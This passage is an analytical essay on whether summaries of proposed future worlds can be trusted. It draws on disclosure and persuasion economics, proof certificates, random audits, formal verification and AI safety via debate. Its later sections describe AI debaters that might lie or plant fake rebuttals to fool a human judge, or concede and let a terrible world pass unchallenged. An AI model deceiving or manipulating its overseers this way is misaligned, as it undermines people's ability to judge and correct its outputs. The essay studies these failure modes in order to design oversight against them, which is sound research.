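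The main result about the first extreme, called unravelling, goes back to Grossman (1981), *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), *Good News and Bad News*. Suppose that W's value is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 10, and that its builder, who knows the number, wants readers to think it is high. The builder may stay silent but can't state a false number. If readers took silence to mean the average, 5.5, builders of worlds worth 6 or more would speak up. Silence would then mean a value from 1 to 5, with an average of 3, so builders of worlds worth 4 or 5 would speak up too. That would leave 1 to 3, with an average of 2, so a builder with a 3 would speak, and then a builder with a 2. Only the builder of the worst world would have nothing to gain by speaking.

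Milgrom proves a more general version, about a salesman who has data on a product and wants to sell as much of it as possible. The salesman could always reveal everything, so he will never make a report that leaves the buyer with a lower opinion of the product than full disclosure would. But a rational buyer's opinions are right on average, whether they come from the salesman's reports or from full disclosure, so the two averages are equal. Since the reports never produce a lower opinion than full disclosure, they can't produce a higher one either. The salesman therefore conceals nothing that matters to the buyer.

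The same reasoning keeps a reader from being misled by "99.99 per cent of the towns flourish", if the reader knows that a flourishing town is worth +1 and that no town can be worth less than −20,000. The summariser has left out how the other 100 towns are doing, and would have been eager to say so if they were worth only −1 each. The reader therefore assumes the worst and values them at −2,000,000 altogether. Adding 999,900 for the flourishing towns gives −1,000,100, which is correct. But the reader needs to know how bad a town can be. Milgrom notes that the model has no equilibrium of this kind if there is no worst case to assume.

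### When silence is ambiguous

Unravelling requires readers to know that the summariser is holding something back. In Milgrom's model, the buyer can even verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." But real summarisers may leave something out because they don't know it.

Suppose half of all builders never learn what their worlds are worth and can't prove that they don't know. Informed builders with values of 1 to 4 now stay silent along with the ignorant ones. Readers who hear nothing should estimate the value at about 4.6, so a builder gains by hiding a 4 but not a 5. Builders of bad worlds benefit because readers can't tell them apart from builders who really don't know. Ignorance is an especially plausible excuse in the world of a million towns, because the 100 miserable towns are hidden and a summariser might really have missed them.

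Being able to hide bad results can also affect which worlds people build. Suppose a builder cares only about what readers will think, and must choose between a world certain to be worth 6 and a gamble equally likely to produce a 1 or a 10. The gamble is worse on average, at 5.5. But if it produces a 1, the builder can stay silent and let readers estimate 4.6. Readers' estimates then average about 7.3, so the builder takes the gamble. If many builders do this, readers will eventually learn to lower their estimates when a builder is silent, but by then some of the bad worlds will exist.

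A more serious problem is that readers can take in only so much. Milgrom considers a buyer who can absorb only k of the salesman's N pieces of data. In one equilibrium, the salesman always shows the k most favourable pieces, and the buyer infers only that none of the others is better than the worst one shown. Similarly, a reader with time for 1,000 reports on single towns would see 1,000 towns worth +1 each, and could conclude that none of the other 999,000 was worth more. That conclusion would be true, but the reader would still know almost nothing about the world's value. Every summary that relies on examples has this weakness, however sceptical its reader is. A total would avoid it, because a total is a single piece of data, but only if readers had some assurance that it was true.

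Silence is also hard to interpret when the summariser doesn't know what readers want. Bond and Zeng (2018), in *Silence is Safest*, argue that saying nothing can then be the least risky choice. They cite evidence that the highest-rated restaurants don't disclose their hygiene ratings, while restaurants somewhat below them do, to stand out from worse ones. A diner who assumed the worst about every restaurant that didn't disclose its rating would avoid some of the best. Similarly, the builder of a contented but uniform society might not know whether readers would admire or deplore the uniformity, and so might leave it out.

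### When the summariser can lie

If a summariser can lie without penalty and readers can't check, silence no longer matters much, because a summariser with bad news can report good news instead. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* (2024) describes the extreme case, in which the informed party wants the same decision whatever the facts are, so its messages convey nothing. A builder who wants readers to choose W however bad it is would praise W in any case, so readers should ignore the praise.

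When the two sides' interests partly agree, the informed party in effect reports only which of several ranges the truth lies in, as the economists Joel Sobel and Vincent Crawford showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). A standard example shows why. Suppose W's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and the summariser wants readers to think it is 10 points higher than it is. If readers believed exact numbers, the summariser would add 10. Readers who expected this would subtract 10, so the summariser would add 20, and so on until the numbers meant nothing.

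Readers can sometimes trust a summariser's vague words when they couldn't trust its exact numbers. Suppose the summariser says "low" for values below 30 and "high" for the rest. Readers take "low" to mean 15 on average and "high" to mean 65. If the true value is exactly 30, the summariser wants readers to believe 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65, so it has no preference between the words. It prefers "low" below 30 and "high" above 30, so it uses both words honestly even though it is free to lie.

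With a bias of 10 points, this summariser can use at most two honest words. If it wanted to exaggerate by only 1 point, it could use as many as seven. With a bias of 25 points or more, no message would be informative. Crawford and Sobel prove under further assumptions that readers do better as the two sides' preferences become more similar. A reader who suspects a slight bias should therefore treat an exact figure like −1,000,100 as a rough one, unless it comes with something that makes lying difficult.

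### Choosing which test to run

A summariser can gain a lot without lying or hiding anything. In *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), Kamenica and Gentzkow imagine a prosecutor who wants convictions and a judge who wants to decide correctly. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor decides what to investigate, for instance by choosing witnesses and forensic tests, but must report the full result to the judge, who knows how the investigation worked.

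With no investigation, the judge acquits everyone. A perfect investigation would lead to convictions in 30% of cases. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three-sevenths of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, that is all 30 guilty ones and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. When the investigation points to guilt, the chance of guilt is therefore exactly 50%, which is just enough for the judge to convict. The judge convicts 60% of defendants while knowing that 70% are innocent.

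The judge makes no mistake about the probabilities. Sixty defendants each have a 50% chance of being guilty and the other forty have no chance, so the average is still the original 30%. The prosecutor gains because the judge switches from acquitting to convicting at 50%. Raising a defendant's probability of guilt from 30% to 50% leads to a conviction, while lowering it to zero doesn't hurt the prosecutor, because the judge would have acquitted at 30% anyway.

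The model assumes that the prosecutor can't suppress a disappointing result. Kamenica and Gentzkow point out that American prosecutors have to disclose material evidence that favours the accused, and that medical researchers have to register a trial before enrolling patients if they want a major journal to consider it. They also show that the outcome is the same if the prosecutor may conceal results, as long as the judge knows which investigation took place and can verify whatever the prosecutor discloses. So even strict rules about honesty and disclosure don't solve the problem.

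Suppose that 30 of 100 candidate worlds are good, and that a reader accepts a world if it is at least as likely to be good as bad. A summariser who wants acceptances can design a test that all the good worlds pass, along with 30 of the bad ones. The reader then accepts 60 worlds, half of which are bad, and rejects 40, all of which are bad. That makes 70 correct decisions out of 100. Rejecting every world without reading anything would also have been right 70 times, so the summaries have not made the reader's decisions more accurate overall.

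How often readers accept worlds doesn't determine how many of them are good. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (Rosenthal, 2025) considers a prosecutor who doesn't know how many defendants are guilty but knows that the court convicts 40% of them. If the judge follows the same rule as before, each convicted defendant had at least a 50% chance of being guilty and each acquitted one at most a 50% chance. The share of guilty defendants could then be anything from 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% to 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 70%. Likewise, if readers accept 40% of the worlds they read about, the share of good ones could be anywhere from 20% to 70%.

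Readers can do better by asking for stronger evidence than they need. If a reader accepts a world only when it is at least 90% likely to be good, the summariser's best test passes the 30 good worlds and only about 3 of the bad ones. The reader has to announce this stricter standard before the summariser chooses the test and keep to it afterwards, even when a world with a 60% chance of being good looks worth accepting.

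## Summaries that can be checked without trusting their author

Even a reader with a strict standard of evidence has to trust the summariser's report of that evidence. A certificate removes the need for that trust because the reader can check it directly. For example, a reader who is told that 83 is a factor of 8,051 can confirm by division that 8,051 isn't prime.

### What a certificate has to do

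Certificates work for a kind of claim if every true claim of that kind has one, no false claim does, and checking one takes much less work than settling the claim from scratch. For example, 8,053 is prime, so if a liar says it has a factor and offers any number between 1 and 8,053, a single division will show that the number doesn't divide it evenly.

Computer scientists classify yes-or-no questions by which answers have certificates that a computer can check quickly, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. The class *NP* contains the questions whose yes answers all have such certificates, and *co-NP* contains those whose no answers all do. "Does this number have a factor other than 1 and itself?" belongs to both, since such a factor proves a yes and a certificate of primality proves a no.

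Other questions seem to have short certificates for only one of their two answers. One example is whether three colours are enough to colour the points of a network so that every line joins two different colours. A successful colouring is a certificate for yes. Checking that every colouring fails would prove a no, but a network of 100 points has about 5 × 10⁴⁷ colourings. Most computer scientists expect that no system of short certificates covers every uncolourable network.

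A question can be in NP even if its certificates are extremely hard to find. Readers of a summary can therefore leave the search to the summariser and only check the certificate.

### Fifty towns, or nearly all of them

Suppose that someone reading a summary of the world of a million towns can visit any town and recognise its value. The reader also knows that values add and that every town is worth between −20,000 and +1. The summariser can then prove that the world's total is negative by naming 50 of the miserable towns. The reader visits them and finds that they are worth −1,000,000 altogether. Even if each of the other 999,950 towns is worth +1, the total is −50. Naming 49 would not be enough, because the total could then be as high as +19,951.

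Now suppose that all million towns are worth +1 and the summariser wants to prove that the total is positive. Any town the reader hasn't visited might be worth −20,000. After 999,950 visits, the last 50 towns could still bring the total down to −50, so proving it positive by inspection alone takes at least 999,951 visits. The summariser can't reduce this number by choosing which towns the reader visits, because any town left out could still be worth −20,000.

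The hard part here is inspecting the values, whereas NP and co-NP concern the difficulty of computing. A computer with a full table of values could add them up quickly. But in both settings, one kind of answer has a short certificate and the other doesn't.

Part of the difference is logical. One example proves that a world contains a hell, but the claim that it contains none is about every place in it. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) draws the same contrast for software, where a test can show that an error exists but a proof of correctness has to cover all cases. Keles is fairly confident in reports of a bug and much less confident in reports that a system is verified.

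The rest of the difference comes from assuming that a town can be bad to a much greater degree than it can be good. The table gives the fewest visits that could prove each verdict for a million towns.

| Possible value of a town | Visits to prove the total negative | Visits to prove the total positive |
|---|---|---|
| −20,000 to +1 | 50 | 999,951 |
| −1 to +1 | 500,001 | 500,001 |
| −1 to +20,000 | 999,951 | 50 |

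So someone who thinks the best lives could be as good as the worst are bad has less reason to expect hells to be easier to demonstrate than heavens.

How a world's badness is spread also affects how much a reader must inspect. If all million towns are worth −1.0001, a reader would have to visit 499,976 of them to prove that the total is negative, because the rest might all be worth +1. Mild, universal evils take much more inspection to demonstrate than extreme ones that someone has already found.

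### Visiting towns at random

Random sampling has the opposite strength. In the world of mild misery, every town a visitor picks is bad. If the total were positive, fewer than half of the towns could be worth −1.0001, so a visitor would pick five such towns in a row less than 4% of the time.

In the world with 100 hidden hells, about 90% of 1,000-town samples miss all of them and have an average value of exactly +1. A sample that includes one hell has an average of about −19. No sample of that size has an average close to the true one, −1.0001.

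An inspector who wants reasonable assurance needs a much larger sample. A negative total requires at least 50 towns worth less than +1, and it takes about 58,000 random visits to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of 50 such towns. If every town visited is worth +1, the inspector can be fairly confident that the total isn't negative.

This number depends mainly on how bad a town can be. Suppose the best possible town is worth +1 and the worst −L. Each town can then fall short of +1 by at most L + 1, so the total can be negative only if more than one town in every L + 1 falls short. If so, about 3(L + 1) random visits will find such a town with 95% probability, because the chance of missing them all is about e⁻³, or 5%. For L = 20,000 this gives 60,000 visits, slightly more than 58,000 because the formula allows repeat visits to the same town. A world of a billion towns would need about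 the same number. But if there is no limit to how bad a town can be, even visiting almost every town proves nothing about the total, because a single unvisited town could outweigh the rest.

All of this assumes that every town is equally likely to be visited and that visitors can see how bad it is. If the builder leaves the 100 miserable towns off the inspector's register, no sample of any size will find them. Sampling also fails if the builder learns the choices in advance and can clean up those towns. If visitors recognise a miserable town only half the time, the inspector needs about 116,000 visits instead of 58,000. Concealment is therefore a bigger problem than rarity, which a larger sample can overcome.

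### Elections, single facts and coded proofs

Random checks work well for elections. In a *risk-limiting audit*, officials compare randomly chosen paper ballots with the machines' records of them. They continue until the evidence for the reported winner is strong enough, or they have counted every ballot by hand. Suppose the machines recorded a million ballots and gave the winner a lead of 20,000. One misread ballot changes the lead by at most two votes, so if the other candidate really won, the machines must have misread at least 10,000 ballots, or one in 100. A random sample of about 300 ballots would then have a 95% chance of including at least one misread ballot.

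The audit takes little work because no ballot counts for much more than another, whereas in a world one terrible town can cancel out 20,000 pleasant ones. Officials also have all the ballots on paper and must keep them safe until the audit, but nobody has a comparable archive of a world.

When a reader can make very few checks, choosing them at random may not be best. In *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (2004), Jacob Glazer and Ariel Rubinstein studied a listener who can check only one fact. In a simple case of their problem, a world has two regions, each equally likely to have any value from 0 to 1, and a reader wants to accept the world if the values add up to at least 1. A reader who visits one region at random and accepts the world if that region is worth at least 1/2 will be wrong a quarter of the time. The reader does better by letting the summariser, who wants the world accepted, choose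 the region, and accepting only if it is worth at least 2/3. The reader is then wrong only a sixth of the time, because a summariser who can't show a region worth 2/3 has revealed that both are worth less. This works only because each region is half of the world, whereas in a world of a million towns, almost any summariser could find one pleasant town to show the reader.

A 1992 theorem about *probabilistically checkable proofs* seems to offer much more. An author can rewrite a certificate for any claim in NP, at moderately greater length, so that a reader needs to look at only a small, fixed number of randomly chosen symbols. The reader will always accept a correct proof, and will reject any attempted proof of a false claim at least half the time. After 20 independent checks, the chance of accepting a false claim is less than one in a million.

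An error in an ordinary proof may occupy a single line, just as a miserable town may occupy a single entry in a register, so someone who reads a few lines at random will probably miss it. Rewriting the proof or register in a suitable code spreads each entry across the whole text. One simple code takes a list of zeros and ones and records, for every possible selection of entries, whether the number of ones is odd. Changing one entry changes half of these records, because half of all selections include it. This code is far too long for large lists, but much shorter ones exist.

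To apply the theorem to W, somebody would have to write a complete record of W, encode it, and fix the text before the reader chose where to look. An author who could wait for each question could invent a suitable answer. Some proofs let the reader sample the record as well as the proof, but they show only that the record is close to one for which the claim is true. A world with 100 hells differs from a thoroughly pleasant one in only one town out of 10,000, so closeness isn't enough unless the record itself is in a suitable code. Even then, the reader checks only the record, and if its author left out the 100 towns, the encoded version leaves them out too.

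### Proofs that cover every case

An all-clear can rest on proof instead of inspection. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, describes a project with its partner Theorem in which the AI model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Engineers usually test such code by *fuzzing*, running it on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and watching for crashes. Fuzzing samples the possible inputs, so it can miss a rare fatal one. A proof can cover all inputs together because it works from the program's instructions instead of trying inputs one by one.

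According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show that from each of 239 starting points for tests, the program will finish normally on any input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. Nobody could try all those inputs, since there are more possible 40-byte inputs than atoms in the observable universe. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) adds that Claude found hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them.

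Someone who knew the rules that govern all of a world's towns might likewise prove, without visiting any of them, that no town could ever fall below a certain level. The proof would replace the 999,951 visits.

Such proofs can be far too long for anyone to read. *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a computer-checked proof that Claude wrote in 11 days. The theorem fits on one line, but the proof has 13 million lines. Readers can rely on it because a program called a *proof checker* confirms that every step follows from the earlier ones. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if an AI hallucinates nonsense when writing proofs, because the checker will reject any invalid proof.

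De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, argued that a proof nobody reads can't give anyone confidence. They thought mathematicians come to believe a theorem by discussing its proof, restating it and using it in other work, and that nobody would do this for thousands of tedious lines of proof about a program. They described an American and a Japanese group of topologists who announced contradictory results. The groups exchanged proofs, and neither could find a mistake in the other's. A third group later supported the Americans.

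A proof checker largely answers this worry, because if both groups had stated their results in its language, at least one of the proofs would have failed. De Millo and colleagues also predicted that a verifier would never output "VERIFIED" for a real program, and the proofs of 2026 have shown that they were wrong. But faster proving doesn't answer another of their objections, which is that what people want from a program starts out informal while the program is formal, so the step from one to the other has to be informal too.

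### From the claim to the formula

*Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026) describes this step by distinguishing a claim, an artefact and a verdict. The claim is what an author states in words. The artefact is what the computer checks, such as a formal theorem, and the verdict is the computer's answer. If the claim is "Nobody in W is miserable", the artefact might be "Every entry in this register has a welfare score of at least 0". The verdict "proof accepted" shows only that the artefact follows from the axioms.

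Eigner and colleagues call an artefact *statement-faithful* if it establishes the claim with the same objects, the same "for all" and "there exists" quantifiers in the same order, and the same assumptions. The conclusion must also match in every quantitative detail, and everything the claim mentions must exist and be well defined. The example fails this test because people in W might be missing from the register.

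The last requirement guards against a real trap. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) point out that Lean, a widely used language for formal proofs, defines the smallest member of an empty set of natural numbers as 0. Suppose a summariser defines a world's lowest welfare score with a similar convention. If the register is empty, the lowest score is 0, and the checker will accept a proof that nobody scores below 0.

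Bastounis and colleagues also found mismatches in the Lean version of OpenAI's 2026 proof that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down. In one place, the written paper bounds a function using four more derivatives than the result has, but the corresponding Lean theorem needs five, so it proves something weaker. The Lean proof still establishes the main theorem, but it doesn't show that every step of the written argument is right.

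In a simpler experiment, they gave ChatGPT a true statement about the polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1 with a faulty proof that factorised it as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). When they asked ChatGPT to put the argument into Lean, it returned a valid proof with the correct factors. This proof verified the statement, but the original argument was still wrong.

Eigner and colleagues call an artefact *argument-faithful* if it also follows the author's reasoning. A reader who only wants to know whether W is a hellworld doesn't need this. But if a summary gives reasons for its verdict and the reader intends to use them to judge other worlds, a proof of the verdict that uses different reasoning is no evidence that those reasons are correct.

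No procedure can guarantee a faithful translation in every case. Bastounis and colleagues prove that deciding whether a mathematical definition refers to anything is, in general, harder than the *halting problem*, which is to decide whether any given program will eventually stop. Like Rice's theorem, this result is about all possible cases, and many particular translations are easy to confirm. Eigner and colleagues conclude that a person has to settle the doubtful ones. They recommend fixing the list of claims before checking begins and treating each reading of an ambiguous claim as a separate claim. They also warn that several AIs may agree only because they all misread the claim the same way.

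One of their tests would work particularly well for worlds. The auditor changes one item in the data and runs the check again. If someone has a proof that W is good, the auditor can add 100 miserable towns to the model of W and see whether the proof still holds. If it does, the proof never depended on W having no such towns.

### From the model to the world

Even if the translation is perfect, the proof is still about a model. The philosopher James Fetzer argued in *Program verification* (1988) that people can prove things about an algorithm, which is a logical structure, but not about how a program will make a machine behave. He concluded that a completely reliable guarantee of a program's performance is "not even a theoretical possibility".

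Many computer scientists were outraged, and a published letter, *Editorial Process Verification*, protested that program verification had never aimed at an absolute guarantee. *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (Barwise, 1989) reports another reply, in which Bevier, Smith and Young argued that physical circuits behave so much like their mathematical counterparts that the difference hardly matters. Fetzer was right that proof can't give certainty about a physical machine, but it can still be excellent evidence about one, as his critics argued.

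The logician Barwise thought that both sides risked what he called the Fallacy of Identification, confusing a mathematical model with the thing it models. He thought models of computers were unusually good, but a computer system also has surroundings and users, and a model of a user may need to include beliefs, desires and physical abilities. Barwise wrote that modelling the solar system is "a piece of cake" by comparison. Since much of a world's value depends on the minds in it, a model of W would have to get right what Barwise thought was hardest to model.

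A recent bug shows how something outside the model can go wrong. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes a test of a verified version of zlib, a program for compressing data. In 105 million runs, the verified code had no memory errors, but the test found two bugs outside what the proofs covered. One was in the Lean runtime, the supporting software the program needed to run.

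For a world W, let M be the model that the proof is about, F the formula that scores it, and s the value stated in the summary. The summary's error is then at most the sum of three gaps:

|V(W) − s| ≤ |V(W) − F(W)| + |F(W) − F(M)| + |F(M) − s|

The first gap is between the reader's standard and the formula, the second is between the world and the model, and the third is between the model's score and the summary. A proof can eliminate the third gap without reducing the other two. For example, if M omits the 100 miserable towns, a summariser could prove M's exact total, and the summary would still be wrong about W by 2,000,000.

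A summary is therefore "provably faithful" to a world only if we assume that the model M matches the world W closely enough and that F matches the reader's value function V. Nobody can yet compare M with W for a possible future. But if the future is a plan, its builders can try to make the world match the model, and inspectors can later check whether they succeeded.

### Whether the formula captures goodness

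"The program never crashes" is a good specification because nearly everybody knows what it means and wants it. Keles compares the parts of software closest to its users to a car seat. An engine has measurable requirements, but no formula defines a good seat. The goodness of a world is at least as hard to define, and a summariser who chooses the formula can prove almost anything. Ladkin (2019) observes in *Fetzer* that it takes one line to prove that a program meets a specification logically equivalent to "true".

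If a builder searches for worlds with a high F, and F leaves out something that matters to the reader, the search may find a siren or marketing world. A proof that its F is high would still be valid. De Millo and colleagues noticed that proving a program matches its specification has value only if people derived the two independently, and that in practice people adjust each to fit the other. Someone who designs both a world and the formula for judging it can easily do the same.

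The formula can cover much less if the summariser is trying to show that W is terrible rather than good. They need only one condition that the reader accepts as enough to make a world terrible, such as the torture of most of its inhabitants, and a proof that W meets it. The formula can leave out the reader's other values. But to prove that W is good, the summariser needs a formula that includes everything that could make a world bad. So even if inspection took no effort, terrible worlds would still be easier to certify than good ones.

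### What the reader still has to trust

A proof can leave a reader with much less to trust. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used AI agents at Google DeepMind to prove security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal. The agents produced about 6.5 million lines of proof that a machine can check. The proof rests on about 26,000 lines that people must trust, including the specifications and a description of how the processor behaves. The table lists the main things people must still trust, with their counterparts for a world.

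| Still to trust | In proofs about software | In a proof about a world |
|---|---|---|
| The checker | The program that accepts or rejects proofs | The same |
| The model's rules | How the processor and operating system behave | How people, institutions and nature behave |
| The data | That the verified code is the code in use | That the record leaves nobody out |
| The specification | That "no crash" is the property users need | That the formula captures what makes a world good |
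| The scope | That inputs stay under 64 MB | That nothing important happens outside the places and times covered |

The checker, in the first row, is the least worrying, because many people can examine it and reuse it for every world. The data are harder to trust, because each new world needs a new record, and somebody has to collect it. If the summariser collects it, the reader still has to trust the summariser, even with a proof.

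Keles argues that people should stop speaking of "verified software" and instead name the program and the properties verified. In the past, readers could assume that the verified properties of a famous program weren't trivial, because its makers' reputations were at stake and other experts had studied the work. Even those programs had bugs. Keles guesses that AI may have multiplied the amount of "formally verified software" a thousandfold, and experts can't study all of it as closely. A reader of a proof about W should likewise ask exactly what it proves and who has examined its assumptions.

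### Worlds built to be checked

People who choose among possible futures can prefer worlds that are easy to check, much as a programmer can write a program that returns a certificate with every answer.

One way is to limit how bad any part of the world can get. Suppose that no town can fall below −10, because anyone may leave at any time and always has somewhere decent to go. A negative total then requires at least one town in 11 to score below +1, and 32 random visits would find one with 95% probability, instead of the 58,000 needed before. The limit is still a claim about every town, but if all towns run under the same rules, it may be possible to prove the limit from those rules, and inspectors can concentrate on whether people really are free to leave.

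Builders can also keep complete records, finalize them before anyone knows which parts inspectors will choose, and give copies to several independent groups. These precautions help protect the records from tampering, as sealed ballot boxes protect votes. Some changes may be necessary before a proof is possible, just as the flawed libraries needed repairs.

Making a world easier to check can make it worse by many standards. If inspectors can look anywhere, the inhabitants have little privacy, and if every town must follow the same simple rules, there is less room for unusual ways of life. The best world that can be certified may therefore be worse than the best world, but it may still be the better choice for someone who can't tell the best world from a siren world.

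A proof can also make people careless. De Millo and colleagues called this the Titanic effect. The designers of the programming language Euclid expected people to verify every program written in it, so they made no special provision for errors while a program ran. The builders of a certified world might see no need for rescue services or ways to undo their decisions. If the model were wrong, the world would lack these protections against disasters the proof had failed to exclude.

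Worlds that nobody designed to be checked may still have certificates of badness, but someone has to find them. In the world with 100 hidden hells, a person visiting towns at random would need about 495,000 visits, on average, to find 50 hells, which is enough to prove that the total is negative. The reader could then confirm the result in 50 visits. A summariser who wants the reader to accept W has no reason to look for them.

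## Setting rival summarisers against each other

A summariser who wants the reader to accept a world has no reason to look for its hidden hells, but a rival who wants the reader to reject it has one. A reader who can't check either summariser might still learn a lot by listening to both.

### Competition between interested parties

Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examined the conventional wisdom that people competing to influence a decision will bring out all the relevant information. In their model, the parties can prove whatever they disclose, so they can hide things but can't lie. A sophisticated reader who knows what each party wants may not need competition, because they assume that whatever a party withholds would hurt its case. Competition doesn't always give a naive or poorly informed reader enough help, but it can if the parties'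 interests are sufficiently opposed.

Suppose a naive reader believes whatever the disclosed facts suggest. A defender of W wants the reader to value it highly, and a critic wants the reader to value it low. Both know what every town is worth and can prove it. If the reader's estimate is too high, the critic can lower it to the true value by disclosing everything, and if it is too low, the defender can raise it the same way. The estimate can therefore settle only at the true value, and the reader doesn't need to work out what either side is hiding.

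Competition between summarisers fails if their interests aren't opposed. Two summarisers who both own shares in W will both describe its pleasant towns. Builders selling different worlds have more reason to criticise each other, but if both worlds contain the same kind of hidden misery, each builder may avoid the subject in case readers reject both. Competition also can't reveal what neither side has found. Milgrom and Roberts conclude that in some settings, readers need both competition and sophisticated scepticism.

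### Objections to objections

Armstrong proposed a similar idea in *Can there be an indescribable hellworld?* If someone can always explain what is wrong with a hellworld, then a corrigible and trustworthy AI that debated proposals, or acted as a devil's advocate, would be enough to avoid hellworlds. Armstrong thought that anyone who built such an AI would probably have solved the whole problem of friendly AI. The claim therefore depends heavily on the AI being trustworthy. An AI trained only to argue against proposals would learn to make objections that persuade people, whether or not they were sound.

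In December 2020, Abram Demski tried to do without a trustworthy debater in *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*. The argument starts from the hypothesis that there are no indescribable hellworlds, so every terrible proposal has a *defeater*, an explanation that shows it to be bad. But a clever fake can look just like a real defeater, so Demski assumes that bad defeaters have defeaters too, and so on at every level. As with the original hypothesis, much of the reason is that it's hard to see what it would mean for an argument to be bad in a way that nobody could explain.

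Two AIs then play a game in which one makes a proposal and they take turns replying until neither has anything to add or the game stops at random. After each turn, a human judges the new contribution on the assumption that nobody will refute it. If it seems to defeat the previous argument decisively, the speaker gains 1 point and the opponent loses 2. Conceding or saying something unconvincing scores 0.

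In Demski's example, someone finds a $100 bill and asks what to do with it. One AI suggests buying a kitten. The second AI objects that the person may have to move to a flat that doesn't allow pets, and suggests doughnuts for the office instead. The first AI replies that a friend could take the kitten and that the person's colleagues are too health-conscious to eat many doughnuts. The second AI concedes. Each AI has convinced the judge once, so each has gained 1 point and lost 2.

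The penalty has to be larger than the reward because the game might stop before anyone exposes a lie. Suppose a debater with no honest reply left is considering a dishonest one, which would fool the judge until the opponent answered it. If the reward is 1, the penalty is L, and the game stops before the opponent answers with probability p, the lie is worth 1 − (1 − p)L on average. With a penalty of 1, this comes to p, so the debater always gains a little by lying. With a penalty of 2, it comes to 2p − 1, which is negative when p is below one half. Against an honest opponent, a debater therefore does best to be honest and to concede when beaten. If both debaters do this, neither gains by changing, which Demski calls the honest equilibrium.

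The game may have other equilibria, because a good argument might have a fake defeater that fools the judge. Suppose the defender calls a hellworld pleasant and the critic knows where the hells are. The critic gains 1 point by exposing them, but then loses 2 if the defender discredits the exposure with another lie. If the chance of this is q, exposing the hells is worth 1 − 2q, ignoring later turns. A critic who thinks q is more than a half will concede, and the hellworld will pass without objection. In the honest equilibrium, critics also concede immediately, because the proposals are good, so a reader who sees a critic concede can't tell which equilibrium the debaters are in.

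The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah made a more general objection in the comments. If every argument, honest or not, has a reply that will convince the judge, then nothing in the game distinguishes honesty from dishonesty, and no scoring rule can make honesty the only equilibrium. Demski accepted this and added a note to the post. According to the note, Shah thinks we have to assume that debaters can't always find a convincing dishonest reply, while Demski would prefer to assume only that such replies are harder to find during training. Demski also conceded that the post gives little reason to prefer its unequal scores. The method therefore requires both that bad arguments have defeaters and that truth is easier to defend than falsehood.

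### Trees of questions and zero-sum scores

Shah thought that debate relies on an assumption called *weak factored cognition*. A question such as "Is W good?" can branch into a tree of subquestions, ending in ones that a person can answer directly. The assumption is that every question with a correct answer has a tree in which a person can verify the answers at the ends of the branches, and can verify each higher answer given the correct answers below it. The person must also never accept a wrong answer on the basis of correct ones. A stronger version requires that people can build the tree themselves, but for debate it's enough if the debaters can find it.

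If the tree is finite, an honest debater who speaks first will always win. The debater gives the answer along with the subanswers that support it. The opponent must dispute one of these, and the debater supports it in the same way. Each exchange moves the dispute one level down the tree, until it reaches something the judge can verify.

Demski replied that an opponent might refuse to go down the tree. The opponent could respond to an argument that 2 + 2 = 4 by insisting that it contains a mistake somewhere, because a different argument shows that 2 + 2 = 5. The opponent could then challenge the honest debater to find the mistake in that second argument, which might branch into new subquestions for ever. The rules can prevent this by making the opponent dispute a particular step. But Demski also pointed out that an answer can be correct even if no convincing argument for it exists, and rules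 can't fix that. If a world's value depends on millions of interacting features, for example, the world might be terrible even though no tree of simpler questions leads to that verdict.

Vojtech Kovarik, whose argument Demski quotes, thinks debates should be zero-sum, so that one side gains exactly what the other loses. Suppose a critic notices a fatal flaw that is hard to explain. Pointing it out would raise the critic's chance of winning by 5%, but there is a 10% chance it would confuse the judge. The critic will mention the flaw if the debate counts as a draw when the judge is confused, but will keep quiet if both sides lose. Demski's scores create a similar problem. The two debaters together lose a point whenever one refutes the other, so debaters who cared about their combined score would never object to anything.

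With zero-sum scores, a losing debater has no reason to stop lying. Even so, Kovarik's rule seems safer for readers of summaries. They can at least check whether a desperate argument is any good, but may never notice an objection that a critic left out.

### From a million towns to one

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) had already proposed a zero-sum version. Two AIs each answer a question and then take turns making short statements, and a human decides which AI gave the most true and useful information. The AIs may give the same answer, so neither has to lie. The proposal relies on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues say has to be tested for each setting.

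The world of a million towns shows why debate might be so powerful. Suppose the defender claims every town is worth +1, so the total is 1,000,000. If the critic disagrees, the defender has to give separate totals for the first 500,000 towns and the last 500,000, and the reader checks that they add up to 1,000,000. If the original total is false, at least one of the two smaller totals must be false too, and a well-informed critic can say which. The defender then splits that half in the same way, and so on. After 20 rounds only one town is left, since 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. The defender has said this town is worth +1, but the reader visits it and finds it is worth −20,000.

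If the defender was telling the truth, the critic can only lead the reader to a town that really is worth +1, so a single visit settles the dispute whoever is right. Without a critic, proving that the total was positive took at least 999,951 visits. The debate can replace all but one of them because a critic who knew every town and wanted to win would have led the reader to a false claim if one existed.

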